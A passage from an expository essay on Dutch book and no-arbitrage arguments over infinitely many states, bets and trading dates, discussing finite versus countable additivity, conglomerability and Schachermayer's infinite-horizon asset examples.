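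### No arbitrage, but a free lunch

Requiring no arbitrage is stricter than requiring coherence, and it rules out some of these probabilities. How many it rules out depends on which events count as impossible.

Schervish and colleagues allow any choice of impossible events that obeys three rules: every subset of an impossible event is impossible, the union of two impossible events is impossible, and the whole set of states is not impossible. They take the states 1, 2, 3, … and declare every finite set of them impossible. The agent trades cash at face value and prices a ticket on any single state at 0.

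These prices allow no arbitrage. A portfolio of cash and finitely many tickets pays the same constant amount in all but finitely many states, and that constant is its price. To be an arbitrage, the portfolio must be free and must gain on a set of states that is not impossible, which means an infinite set. But if it gains on an infinite set, the constant is positive, so the portfolio isn't free.

The agent must also price the 1/n gamble. For any whole number k, the exploiter can build a portfolio of 1/k in cash and, for each state n below k, 1/n − 1/k tickets on that state. The tickets are free, so the portfolio costs 1/k. It pays 1/n in each state n up to k and 1/k in every later state, so it never pays less than the gamble.

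| | Cost | Payoff in state 5 | Payoff in state 50 | Payoff in state 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, k = 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Portfolio, k = 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Portfolio, k = 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| The 1/n gamble | ? | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

If the agent sets a price above 0, the exploiter sells the agent the gamble, buys a portfolio that costs less and keeps the difference. If the agent sets a price of 0, the exploiter takes the gamble for free and gains in every state, and a price below 0 gives the exploiter even more. So the agent has no safe price for the new gamble, even though its earlier prices allowed no arbitrage. This problem never arises under de Finetti's condition, because an agent can always extend coherent prices to another bounded gamble, and here the coherent price is 0.

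The portfolios are a *free lunch*, a notion from the economist David Kreps, even before the agent quotes a price for the gamble. Their cost falls to zero as k grows. The exploiter can throw away whatever a portfolio pays above 1/n and keep a positive payoff in every state, at a cost as close to zero as he likes, though no single portfolio achieves this at zero cost.

The example relies on an odd choice of impossible events. Each portfolio returns at least its cost in every state and makes a profit in the states below k, so it would be an arbitrage if the agent did not call those states impossible. An exploiter who disagrees can collect all the free tickets. The agent could not make this choice under an ordinary reference measure, because a countably additive probability that gives zero to each state on the list gives zero to the whole list.

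However, the free lunch does not depend on that choice. Schervish and colleagues prove that prices which are finitely but not countably additive always permit one. With such prices, there is an increasing sequence of gambles Z₁, Z₂, … whose payoffs approach those of a gamble Z in every state, but whose prices stay at least d below the price of Z, for some d > 0. The exploiter buys Z_m from the agent, sells the agent Z, and keeps the price difference of at least d. He then owes Z − Z_m. In any given state, this debt shrinks to zero as m grows, so his profit approaches at least d.

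The agent with half its probability missing rates every state as possible, so it charges a positive price for any payoff that is never negative and is positive in some state. This makes it safe from all three grades of arbitrage. But it prices the ticket on "n is at most 20" at just under 0.50, so an exploiter who buys the ticket makes a little over 0.50 unless n is above 20. For any given state, he can win in that state by replacing 20 with a large enough number.

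He can also lose nearly 0.50 each time, because every cut-off has states beyond it. This is a different kind of free lunch from the portfolios of cash and tickets, which never lose. Someone who cares only about the worst case would not call the agent exploitable, but someone who believes the reference measure would expect to take nearly 0.50 from it on almost every trade.

*Asset Pricing in an Imperfect World* (2014) links the existence of a countably additive pricing measure to a form of continuity. Roughly, if a payoff changes only slightly on average under some ordinary probability, its price should also change only slightly. The paper calls this continuity "extremely unlikely" unless one assumes it for the purpose. The agent above violates it. Replacing a certain payment of 1 with the ticket on "n is at most 20" lowers the average payoff under the reference measure by a millionth but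 lowers the agent's price by half.

### When a finitely additive pricing probability exists

Infinitely many states alone do not cause these problems. Ordinary probabilities are enough if the agent prices only finitely many gambles and every trade that gains in some state loses in another. Burzoni and colleagues prove that each state then has positive weight under some probability that fits the prices and involves only finitely many states. The 1/n gamble at a price of 0 fails the condition on trades.

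Ordinary probabilities also give the right limits on new prices in this case. For coherent prices in general, Maggis shows that the lowest cost of covering a new gamble equals its highest expected payoff under the finitely additive probabilities that fit the existing prices. This lowest cost may be a limit that no single portfolio achieves. Frongillo's *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) proves a version that needs only countably additive probabilities. It allows any number of states, but requires that there be finitely many underlying gambles and that every state have positive weight under some probability that fits the prices.

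With infinitely many gambles, a fitting probability may have to be only finitely additive. In *Finitely additive equivalent martingale measures* (2010), Berti, Pratelli and Rigo work out when one exists, given a reference measure and a set of bounded trades that the exploiter can combine and reverse. Their first result, which extends de Finetti's theorem, is that a finitely additive probability exists that makes every trade fair and gives zero to every event with probability zero under the reference measure, exactly when no trade is certain to gain more than some fixed positive amount. The 1/n gamble at a price of 0 passes this test, but the probability that fits it gives zero to each single state, including any that have positive probability under the reference measure.

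The second result requires the two to agree exactly on which events are impossible. A finitely additive probability of this kind exists if and only if, for some constant k and some countably additive probability Q that calls the same events impossible as the reference measure,

E_Q[X] ≤ k × (the largest possible loss on X), for every trade X.

An exploiter who can lose at most 1 must have an expected gain of at most k under Q. Taking the 1/n gamble for free fails this test for every k, because the exploiter cannot lose money and has a positive expected gain.

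If the condition holds with k above zero, the pricing probability is the mixture (Q + k p₁)/(1 + k). Here p₁ must give each trade X an expected gain of −E_Q[X]/k, so that the contributions from Q and p₁ cancel. Applying the condition to the reverse of each trade shows that −E_Q[X]/k is never larger than the best possible gain on X. These values are therefore coherent prices, and p₁ exists by de Finetti's theorem.

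Their later paper, *Two versions of the fundamental theorem of asset pricing* (2014), gives an example that shows why p₁ may be unavoidable. The example has an infinite list of assets, each of which costs nothing and either gains 1 or loses 1. Under the reference measure, asset n loses with probability 1/(n + 1)², so the first loses with probability 1/4 and the ninety-ninth with probability 1/10,000. Every pattern of gains and losses among finitely many assets is possible.

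An exploiter can hold any finite combination of these assets. Because all of his positions could lose at once, his largest possible loss always equals his largest possible gain. The condition therefore holds with k = 1, and there is a finitely additive pricing probability that assigns zero to exactly the same events as the reference measure.

No countably additive probability can do the same. The chances of loss have a finite sum, so under the reference measure, with probability 1, only finitely many assets lose. This also holds under any countably additive probability with the same probability-zero events, so the expected gain of asset n approaches 1 as n grows. Fair prices would require that expected gain to be zero for every asset. Under the reference measure, an exploiter who takes the ninety-ninth asset gains 1 with probability 0.9999, and later assets have even better odds. But his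 worst loss is still 1, and dividing his stake among a hundred assets would not reduce it.

For bounded trades, Berti and colleagues also show that this condition is equivalent to a limit on what an exploiter can win with a fixed stake. For any small probability p, there must be a single amount such that every trade risking at most 1 has at most probability p of winning more than that amount. Equivalently, no sequence of trades may approach an arbitrage while their worst possible losses shrink to zero. The endless list of assets meets the condition because the worst loss never shrinks.

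Berti and colleagues defend finitely additive pricing because it rules out arbitrage just as well as the countably additive kind. They acknowledge that these pricing probabilities are almost never unique, that it is unclear how to specify price movements for a numerical calculation, and that the probabilities do not determine how to revise expectations as information arrives, which an agent that trades repeatedly would need to know. In some markets with no countably additive pricing measure, the departure from countable additivity can still be slight, because the finitely additive part p₁ can have an arbitrarily small positive weight.

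## Infinitely many bets and contingencies: must an agent's probabilities be countably additive?

De Finetti's test allows an exploiter only finitely many bets, and his lottery example shows why. An agent that considers every whole number equally likely to win prices each ticket at 0. An exploiter allowed infinitely many bets could take a ticket on every number for free and collect 1 whichever number won, so the agent would be certain to lose 1. With finitely many tickets, the exploiter collects only if one of them wins, which the agent gives probability 0.

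The agent could decline to give tickets away, since a price of 0 makes it merely indifferent to doing so. But Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe bets it would be glad to take. For each number n, the agent pays 2 if n wins and receives 1/2^n if it doesn't. The agent sees almost no risk in any one of these bets. If it takes them all, it loses 2 on the winning number and gains less than 1 on all the others together.

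*Countable Dutch Book Arguments* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) shows that a similar trade, the Dutch book argument for countable additivity, works against any agent whose probabilities are finitely but not countably additive. Suppose an event A can happen in infinitely many mutually exclusive ways, and the agent's price for a ticket that pays 1 if A happens exceeds the sum of its prices for tickets on the separate ways by d. (The price of A can't be lower than that sum, because finite additivity prevents the sum over any finite number of ways from exceeding it.) The exploiter sells the agent the ticket on A and buys from it a ticket on each way, which leaves him d ahead. If A happens, he pays 1 on the first ticket and collects 1 on one of the others. If A doesn't happen, no ticket pays, so he keeps d in either case.

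No finite set of bets exposes such an agent. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns each trial in an infinite series zero probability of success, yet is certain that some trial will succeed. On every bet that finitely many trials can settle, its prices match those of someone who is certain that no trial will succeed.

De Finetti objected that countable additivity forbids spreading probability evenly over a countably infinite set of tickets, even though we may spread it evenly over a thousand. The axiom requires some finite set of tickets to carry at least 99% of the probability, and he found it strange that a purely formal rule should impose such a lopsided opinion.

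### When fair bets make an unfair package

Like its finite counterpart, this argument relies on the assumption that bets which are fair one at a time are also fair together. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, explains why de Finetti accepted this only for finite packages of bets. De Finetti knew that the assumption can fail for money, but he considered it a good approximation when the stakes are small and the bets few, and the arguments for the finite laws of probability need at most three bets. He said that an argument that needs infinitely many bets relies, without justification, on the assumption holding for all of them together.

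Schervish and colleagues also point out that the total payoff from infinitely many bets may be undefined, or may depend on the order in which the gains and losses are added. Suppose that in some state the agent's bets bring in 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Settled in that order, they earn the agent about 0.69. If the exploiter instead settles one bet the agent wins and then five it loses, and keeps repeating this pattern, the agent loses about 0.11 on the same bets.

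That difficulty doesn't protect the agent in de Finetti's lottery. Only one ticket pays in each state, so the agent's total is −1 in any order. The agent can reply that it would never sell the whole set of tickets as a single contract for nothing, because that contract pays 1 for certain and the agent prices it at 1. The exploiter succeeds only if the agent decides on each ticket separately, ignoring the rest. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha 2004) also defends the lottery, by generalizing the betting framework so that Dutch book arguments no longer rule it out.

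### Doubling the stake

Countable additivity wouldn't protect an agent from every infinite package of bets either. Suppose an agent accepts even-money bets on a fair coin. The exploiter stakes 1, doubles his stake after every loss, and stops at his first win. After n losses he has lost 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1, and his next stake is 2^n, so a win leaves him 1 ahead. The chance of n losses in a row is 2^(−n), which shrinks to zero as n grows, so he takes 1 from the agent with probability one.

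If the game must end after ten tosses, the exploiter gains 1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses 1,023 with probability 1/1,024, so the same plan has an expected profit of zero. He is sure to profit only if the number of tosses is unlimited and he can borrow any amount.

He still loses in one state, the one in which he never wins a toss. The philosopher Vann McGee closed this gap in 1999 with a series of bets on when a fair coin first lands tails. The agent's results on the first four are:

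| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | −1 |
| Never | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each bet is worth 1 to the agent on average. For example, the second gives a 1/4 chance of winning 12 and a 1/2 chance of losing 4. The first n bets together are worth n on average. But the agent is ahead after n bets only if the first tails came on toss n, and in that case the next bet wipes out the gain. An agent that accepts the whole series loses 1 in every state.

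This agent's probabilities are countably additive and it accepts exactly the bets that raise its expected utility, so it is safe according to the argument about advanced AI. In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky summarizes the construction as a purported proof that anyone whose utilities have no upper bound is open to a Dutch book.

McGee's bets have led some philosophers, among them Richard Pettigrew, to reject the Dutch book argument for countable additivity. They argue that being open to an infinite Dutch book is no sign of irrationality, since even a sensible opinion about a fair coin is open to one. Lopez-Wild replies with a theorem from lecture notes by the statistician David Freedman. The theorem covers only infinite packages in which the agent's running total stays within some fixed bound in every state, however many of the bets one counts. With that restriction, a Dutch book exists exactly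 when the agent's prices are not countably additive. The lottery package meets the condition because its running total is always 0 or −1, but doubling and McGee's bets do not, because both require the exploiter to have unlimited credit, which finance theorists also forbid.

Lopez-Wild then restates the restriction to allow a package only if the expected values of its finite parts approach the expected value of the whole. This version fails because it excludes the package that the argument depends on. Under the lottery agent's own probabilities, giving away any finite set of tickets has an expected cost of 0, but giving away all of them has an expected cost of 1. The argument should therefore keep Freedman's bound.

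Even with the bound, a defender of countable additivity must explain why it is a fault to be open to an infinite package of bets. Lopez-Wild answers that countably additive agents avoid these losses, so the losses are avoidable, and that accepting an avoidable sure loss is irrational. De Finetti could reply that his agent also avoids them, by refusing the package.

### Satan's apple

Whether an agent can refuse a package depends on how the offers reach it. Arntzenius and colleagues distinguish the cases with a puzzle that involves no probability. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any pieces she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden, and staying there matters more to her than any amount of apple. Satan asks her to consider the first piece by itself. If she takes finitely many of the others, taking the first gives her more apple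 without getting her expelled. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway, so she may as well take the first too. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and God expels her.

Arntzenius and colleagues answer that if Eve makes all her choices at once, her options are whole patterns of taking and leaving pieces. Taking every piece is a bad pattern, and she isn't obliged to take them all just because adding any one piece improves any pattern that lacks it. She has no best pattern, since a million pieces are better than none and a million and one are better still, so she should just choose some large finite number. They treat the lottery and McGee's bets the same way, saying that the agent should accept some large finite set of bets.

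When Eve is offered the pieces one after another, she will do well if she can irrevocably commit to stopping after a million. If she can't, and is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, then in their view she is rationally required to take each piece, and so loses the Garden. They conclude that she is unlucky to lack the ability to bind herself, but not irrational, and that Dutch book arguments have no force when there are infinitely many bets.

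The binding has to be extremely reliable. Suppose that after she resolves to stop, Eve still has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others. Over an endless series, the probability that she takes infinitely many pieces is then one.

Other philosophers resist the idea that ruin can be blameless in this way. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers the principle behind it, that it doesn't count against a decision rule if it ruins only agents who cannot bind themselves. He shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and thinks we should reject it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares Eve with an agent with cyclic preferences, since Eve could also be money-pumped, although her preferences have no obvious defect. The paper concludes that if neither binding nor any other proposed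 solution works, money pump arguments are invalid. That would remove a main support for the claim that only expected utility maximizers are safe from exploitation.

### A sure loss from two trades

So far, the exploiter has needed infinitely many trades or unlimited credit. In an example that the mathematician Lester Dubins sent to de Finetti, the exploiter needs only two trades and never has more than 0.50 at risk.

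1. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. After heads, a machine draws the number n with chance 2^(−n). After tails, it draws a number from de Finetti's lottery, which gives each number a chance of 0.
2. Before hearing the number, the agent prices a ticket on heads at 0.50, and the exploiter buys one.
3. The machine announces the number, say 7. The agent's probability for "heads and 7" was 1/2 × 1/128 = 1/256, and its probability for "tails and 7" was 0. By the ordinary rule for conditional probability, heads is now certain. The same calculation gives the same answer for every other number.
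4. The agent now prices the ticket at 1, and the exploiter sells it back. He has gained 0.50, whichever way the coin landed.

The agent can work all this out before the toss, yet its prices at each moment are coherent. To turn the trade into a Dutch book at the outset, the exploiter would need infinitely many conditional bets, one for each number that might come up. But only one number does come up, so the agent settles at most two bets. It therefore can't object that nobody could place all the bets or that the total depends on their order.

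A finite version of the lottery shows what has gone wrong. Suppose that after tails the machine chooses evenly among the numbers up to some limit. The agent's price for heads, once it has heard the number, is then as follows:

| Number announced | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 1,000,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.999998 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.494 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.488 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1 |

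With a limit of 1,000, any number above about 10 is evidence for tails, and the machine nearly always announces such a number after tails. The exploiter then has to sell at a loss about half the time. With a limit of a million, only numbers above about 20 are evidence for tails. Without a limit, no number is evidence for tails, although the agent still thinks tails is as likely as heads.

### Conglomerability

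Dubins's example violates *conglomerability*. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) defines this property by dividing the possibilities into a finite or infinite list of exclusive cases. If an event's probability would lie between a and b whichever case the agent learned to be true, then its probability must already lie between a and b. In Dubins's example, the probability of heads is now 1/2, but it would be 1 whichever case the agent learned to be true.

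With finitely many cases this can't happen, because the present probability is a weighted average of the later ones. Countable additivity extends the averaging to infinite lists. Howson reports that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 1984 that, under quite general conditions, every probability that is only finitely additive violates conglomerability for some infinite list of cases. Dubins's agent is therefore typical of agents with such probabilities, though an exploiter has to find the right list and arrange for the agent to learn which case is true.

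Hellman and Pintér (2025) prove in *Consistencies of Beliefs* that a single agent's earlier probability is safe from this kind of money pump exactly when it is *disintegrable*, which means roughly that it is the average of the beliefs the agent may later hold. Dubins's agent will later price heads at 1 whatever number it hears, so no earlier price below 1 is safe.

With some agents of this kind, the exploiter can choose which way to move the price. Arntzenius and colleagues consider an agent that gives every whole number the same infinitely small probability and prices "the winning number is odd" at 1/2. The exploiter divides the numbers into groups of one odd number and two even ones, such as {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8} and {5, 10, 12}, and has someone announce which group contains the winner. The agent's price for "odd" then falls to 1/3. With groups of five that each contain one odd number, it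 would fall to 1/5. By choosing the groups in advance, the exploiter can move the price to any fraction between 0 and 1.

The flaw also occurs in forecasting methods that statisticians have proposed. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) mentions Bruce Hill's rule that the next observation is equally likely to fall into each of the gaps between past observations. The rule corresponds to a finitely additive probability and can violate conglomerability.

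### How defenders of finite additivity reply

De Finetti granted that Dubins's example looks paradoxical, but said that such results seem paradoxical only until we get used to them. He also proposed that the agent pick a cut-off before the draw, say 20, then bet on heads if the number is 20 or less and on tails if it is higher. The agent will be wrong only if the coin lands heads and the number exceeds 20, which has a chance of about one in two million. Each higher cut-off does slightly better and none is best, so the agent is in the same position as Eve. Howson accepts that this is a sound way to bet, but objects that it leaves the agent with the same irreconcilable probabilities of 1/2 and 1.

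A cut-off does at least stop the exploiter. Suppose the agent commits to treating any number above 20 simply as "more than 20". When it learns that the number is more than 20, it prices heads at about one in a million. If the exploiter buys a heads ticket for 0.50, he can later sell it for 1 about half the time and for almost nothing otherwise.

The drawback of the commitment is that the agent no longer revises its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule that an agent that learns E should adopt its earlier probabilities given E. If the machine announces 21, the agent must price heads at almost nothing, although heads was certain given 21 under its earlier probabilities. Howson (2014) had accepted this consequence in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* and argued that finitely additive agents should give up conditionalization as a general rule.

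The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trade that the philosopher David Lewis devised against agents that plan to break the rule. Before the draw, the exploiter sells the agent a ticket on heads for 1 and promises a refund unless the number is 21. If 21 comes up, he buys the ticket back for almost nothing. To profit in the other states too, he sells the agent, at the agent's own price, a second ticket that pays out his winnings if 21 comes up. He gains about 0.00000024 in every state. The agent has exchanged a sure loss of 0.50 for one about two million times smaller, with tickets of the same size, and a higher cut-off would shrink the loss on the next number further.

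Arntzenius and colleagues recommend a similar commitment. An agent that foresees both trades and can bind itself should decline the second one in advance, and an agent that can't bind itself will be exploited despite being rational. They admit a drawback of their view, which is that such an agent is certain today that it will hold a different opinion tomorrow, after reasoning faultlessly from new evidence. A machine that can rewrite its own code, as Omohundro imagines, may find it easier than Eve does to bind itself. It also needs less reliability here than she does, because it has to resist only one trade, not an endless series.

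In his last article, published posthumously in 2024, Howson changed his mind and called giving up conditionalization "a strategy of despair". He proposed a rule weaker than countable additivity: if each statement on an infinite list has probability 1, then so does the statement that all of them are true. In Dubins's example, "if the number is n, the coin landed heads" has probability 1 for each n. If all these statements are true, the coin landed heads, so the rule gives heads a probability of 1 and rules out the agent's 1/2. It also rules out de Finetti's lottery, in which "number 1 does not win", "number 2 does not win" and so on each have probability 1 but can't all be true.

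Howson leaves open whether to require countable additivity as well. His weaker rule doesn't stop the exploiter, as a small change to Dubins's example shows. Suppose that after tails each number n has probability 2^(−n)/2, as for the earlier agent with half its probability missing. Every combination of coin and number now has positive probability, so only a statement that is true in every state has probability 1, and the agent satisfies Howson's rule. But whichever number the agent hears, heads is then twice as likely as tails, so the agent's price for a bet on heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The exploiter buys the bet before the agent hears the number, sells it back afterwards and gains 1/6 in every state.

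Countable additivity blocks all such trades when the possible announcements can be listed, but Arntzenius and colleagues show that it doesn't when there are too many to list. Suppose a dart lands at random on a square board, and let R be a vertical strip that covers a third of the board. R contains as many vertical lines as there are points outside it, so we can pair the lines with the points one to one. Somebody then announces which pair contains the dart. If the agent thinks the dart is far more likely to have hit a given line than a given point, its price for a bet on R rises from 1/3 to nearly 1, whichever pair is announced.

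The agent could avoid this loss by having no opinions conditional on events of probability zero, such as the dart's landing in one of these pairs. Arntzenius and colleagues consider that unacceptable, because the agent would then have no guidance on what to think when such an event occurs. Howson's remarks on measurement suggest a less drastic answer. Even in physics, an instrument reports a position only as an interval. A line can be divided into at most countably many such intervals, and countable additivity is enough for countably many cases.

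## Infinitely many trading dates: no arbitrage, yet no equivalent pricing measure

An agent with countably additive probabilities is safe from both de Finetti's lottery and Dubins's machine. But if trading has no last date, the agent can still be almost certain to lose to an exploiter who buys once, sells once, and can never lose more than he paid.

### A price that drifts upward

*Martingale Measures for Discrete Time Processes with Infinite Horizon* (Schachermayer, 1992) describes an asset whose price changes by e + a(n) at step n. A fair coin toss determines whether e is +1 or −1, and a(n) is a number between 0 and 1 that everyone knows in advance. If a(n) = 0.5, for example, the price rises by 1.5 or falls by 0.5. Only the changes matter, so the price may go below zero. The asset gains a(n) on average at step n, which finance theorists call a risk premium because it rewards the holder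 for bearing risk. The fair coin tosses define the reference measure.

A pricing measure has to make each change fair, whatever the earlier tosses were. If q is its probability for a rise at step n, then

q(1 + a(n)) − (1 − q)(1 − a(n)) = 0.

The left side simplifies to 2q − 1 + a(n), so q = (1 − a(n))/2. The pricing measure cancels the upward drift by making rises less likely. For example, when a(n) = 0.5, a rise has probability 0.25 under this measure. The equation has one solution at every step, so there is only one candidate pricing measure, which we call Q.

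No strategy that ends at a fixed date is an arbitrage, for the same reason as in the finite theorem. Q gives every pattern of N tosses a positive probability, and every strategy that ends by toss N has an expected gain of zero under Q. Among events that depend on only the first N tosses, the same ones have probability zero under Q and under the fair coin.

Over the endless sequence, the two measures can differ on which events are possible. If a(n) is always 0.5, then with probability one the long-run share of rises is 1/2 under the fair coin and 1/4 under Q. The event "half of all moves are rises" therefore has probability one under the fair coin and zero under Q. This follows from the law of large numbers, as Dalang, Morton and Willinger showed in *Equivalent martingale measures and no-arbitrage in stochastic securities market models* (1990) for a price that moves up or down by 1 on the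 toss of a biased coin.

### How fast the drift has to fade

If a(n) shrinks towards zero, Q approaches the fair coin, and the law of large numbers no longer separates the two measures. Schachermayer settles these cases with a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani. Either the measures agree on which events are impossible, or some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. They agree exactly when the sum a(1)² + a(2)² + … is finite.

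We can see why the squares matter by following a trader who holds a(n) units of the asset at step n. His gain at that step has mean a(n)² and standard deviation a(n). The means add across steps, and so do the variances, because the tosses are independent. After N steps his total gain has mean V and standard deviation √V, where V is the sum of the first N squares.

| Steps | Average gain if a(n) = 1/(n+1) | Standard deviation | Average gain if a(n) = 1/√(n+1) | Standard deviation |
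|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 13.4 | 3.7 |

With a drift of a(n) = 1/(n+1), later steps add almost nothing, and the trader's result depends on luck however long he trades. Q is then an equivalent pricing measure. With a(n) = 1/√(n+1), the drift still tends to zero, but the average gain slowly outgrows the standard deviation, so his chance of ending with a loss tends to zero as he keeps trading. In this case there is no equivalent pricing measure.

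Schachermayer concedes that this assumption may be unpalatable, since the price must already be "almost a martingale". It rules out a share that pays the same small premium forever, which is what most people who buy shares hope for. For markets in which trading can reproduce every payoff, Balbás, Balbás and Mayoral recover the theorem in *Risk-neutral valuation with infinitely many trading dates* by suitably bounding the Sharpe ratio, the ratio of average gain to standard deviation.

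### Buying at 1 and selling at 2

The trader in the table may run up large losses before his average gain outweighs them. Schachermayer gives a second version in which an exploiter's losses are limited. The price starts at 1, and e + a is the proportional change at each step. With a = 0.5, the price either rises to 2.5 times its value or halves. The exploiter buys at 1 and sells when the price reaches at least 2 or at a deadline, whichever comes first. He can't lose more than 1 because the price never goes below zero.

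With a deadline of three steps, the possible results are:

| Moves | Exploiter's gain | Chance under the fair coin | Chance under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Down, up, up | 2.125 | 0.125 | 0.047 |
| Down, then one up and one down in either order | −0.375 | 0.250 | 0.281 |
| Down, down, down | −0.875 | 0.125 | 0.422 |

The average gain is 0.81 under the fair coin and zero under Q. Under the fair coin, the exploiter's chance of having sold at 2 or more is 0.5 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.625 after three. It passes 0.9 within 100 steps and tends to 1, because a rise and a fall together multiply the price by 1.25. No single plan with a deadline is an arbitrage, because the price may fall at every step until then. But a series of plans with later and later deadlines approaches an arbitrage. Schachermayer calls this a free lunch with bounded risk, and unlike the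 doubling strategy it requires no credit.

Simply holding the asset works only if a is large enough. With a = 0.4, a rise and a fall together multiply the price by 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96, so the price tends to zero. The exploiter can still win by keeping only a fraction a/(1 − a²) of his wealth in the asset, here about 48%. A rise then multiplies his wealth by 1/(1 − a) and a fall multiplies it by 1/(1 + a), so a rise and a fall together multiply it by about 1.19.

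The same rule also works for the first version of the example with a(n) = 1/√(n+1), for which Schachermayer remarks that constructing the trades directly is more challenging. The exploiter starts with 1, holds a(n)/(1 − a(n)²) units of the asset for each unit of his wealth, and stops when he has at least 2. His wealth stays above zero, and the probability that he has stopped is 0.5 after one step, 0.625 after three and about 0.69 after five. This probability tends slowly to 1.

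This rule works because the exploiter's wealth always equals the probability of the tosses so far under the fair coin, divided by their probability under Q. For example, after a rise at the first step, the ratio is 0.5 divided by (1 − a(1))/2, which is 1/(1 − a(1)). The ratio grows without limit when the squares of the a(n) have an infinite sum. When a(n) = 1/(n+1), it converges to a finite value, and the exploiter may never reach a wealth of 2.

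### A coherent agent that is almost sure to lose

Now let Q be an agent's actual opinion, with a = 0.5. Before every toss, the agent thinks the chance of a rise is 0.25, and it considers 1 a fair price for Schachermayer's second asset. Its probabilities are countably additive, it updates them by conditionalization, and it cannot be Dutch-booked. Yet if the exploiter buys the asset from it at 1 and waits for the price to reach 2, the agent loses almost surely under the reference measure.

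The agent, however, considers 1 a fair price, which implies at most an even chance that the price ever reaches 2. If it never does, the exploiter eventually loses nearly everything he paid. Both parties reason correctly from their own probabilities, but they disagree about the long-run proportion of rises, and each assigns probability zero to the proportion the other considers certain.

Over three steps, we would call this agent a poor forecaster rather than an exploitable one, since the exploiter loses with probability 3/8. But as the deadline moves later, the difference between being wrong and being exploitable disappears for anyone who knows the coin is fair. This is awkward for the argument about advanced agents, because the exploiter here needs to be right about the coin, whereas a Dutch book exposes a fault without anyone having to know the facts.

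So whether the agent is exploitable depends on which outcomes we rule out as impossible. If we rule out those to which the agent assigns probability zero, it isn't exploitable. The same is true of any other agent that trades at fair prices under its own countably additive probability and faces an exploiter with limited credit. If we count every sequence of tosses as possible, the agent still isn't exploitable, because the exploiter loses when the price falls at every step. The agent is exploitable only if we rule out the outcomes that have probability zero under the coin's true chances.

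On that last reading, coherence is not enough to leave a capable agent with no exploitable weakness. The agent also has to forecast well and learn fast enough. An agent that believes Q in the first version of the example underestimates the chance of a rise by a(n)/2. With a(n) = 1/√(n+1), its error after a million steps is only 0.0005, but the errors shrink too slowly to protect it. With a(n) = 1/(n+1), the error at that point is 0.0000005, and the agent is safe.

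An agent less sure of Q would lose less. Suppose it gives Q a weight of 99% and the fair coin 1%. Its probability for any pattern of tosses is then at least a hundredth of the fair coin's. If the coin is fair, an exploiter who starts with 1 therefore has an expected final wealth of at most 100, whereas his winnings from an agent certain of Q have no limit. As the tosses come in, the less certain agent's probability for a rise moves towards 0.5 and the exploiter's advantage runs out, but he can almost surely double his money first.

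### Choosing what counts as impossible

A market model has a reference measure because the modeller specifies one. Nobody does this in an argument about agents in general, so it matters whether the theorem requires a reference measure.

*Finance Without Probabilistic Prior Assumptions* (2011) replaces the reference measure with a notion of closeness between states. The pricing probability must give positive weight to every open set of states, meaning a set that contains all states close enough to any of its members. The theorem then holds for one trading period and finitely many assets. For endless sequences of tosses, where two sequences are close if they agree for a long time, this requirement means only that every finite pattern must have positive probability. Both Q and the fair coin meet it. They differ on events that no finite number of tosses can settle, which the requirement does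 not cover.

Other standards leave no ordinary probability. *Complete and competitive financial markets in a complex world* (2020) considers treating all sets "of first category" as negligible. For sequences of tosses, call a set sparse if every finite pattern can be extended so that no sequence beginning with the extended pattern is in the set. A set of first category is a union of at most countably many sparse sets. For example, the sequences whose proportion of rises stays between 0.4 and 0.6 from step 1,000 onward form a sparse set, because after any pattern a long enough run of rises pushes the proportion above 0.6.

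It follows that this standard treats as negligible both the set of sequences in which half of all moves are rises, which has probability one under the fair coin, and the set in which a quarter are, which has probability one under Q. No countably additive probability gives zero to every set of first category here, and the paper takes this as a reason to doubt that economics should insist on countable additivity. *Asset Pricing in an Imperfect World* makes the related point that the usual proofs of the existence of a countably additive pricing measure require somebody to choose a probability first.

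### A market with a satisfied trader

In the coin examples with a fixed drift, a trader who cares only about his average wealth never has a best plan, because he can always do better by trading for longer. Back and Pliska (1991), in *On the fundamental theorem of asset pricing with an infinite state space*, showed that the theorem can also fail in markets where a best plan exists.

In *Projective system approach to the martingale characterization of the absence of arbitrage*, Balbás, Mirás and Muñoz-Bouzo (2001) describe the example using a fair die, rolled until a number other than 6 comes up. The asset's price starts at 1 and halves with every 6. If the rolling ends on roll n, the price jumps to (n² + 2n + 2)/2^n and stays there.

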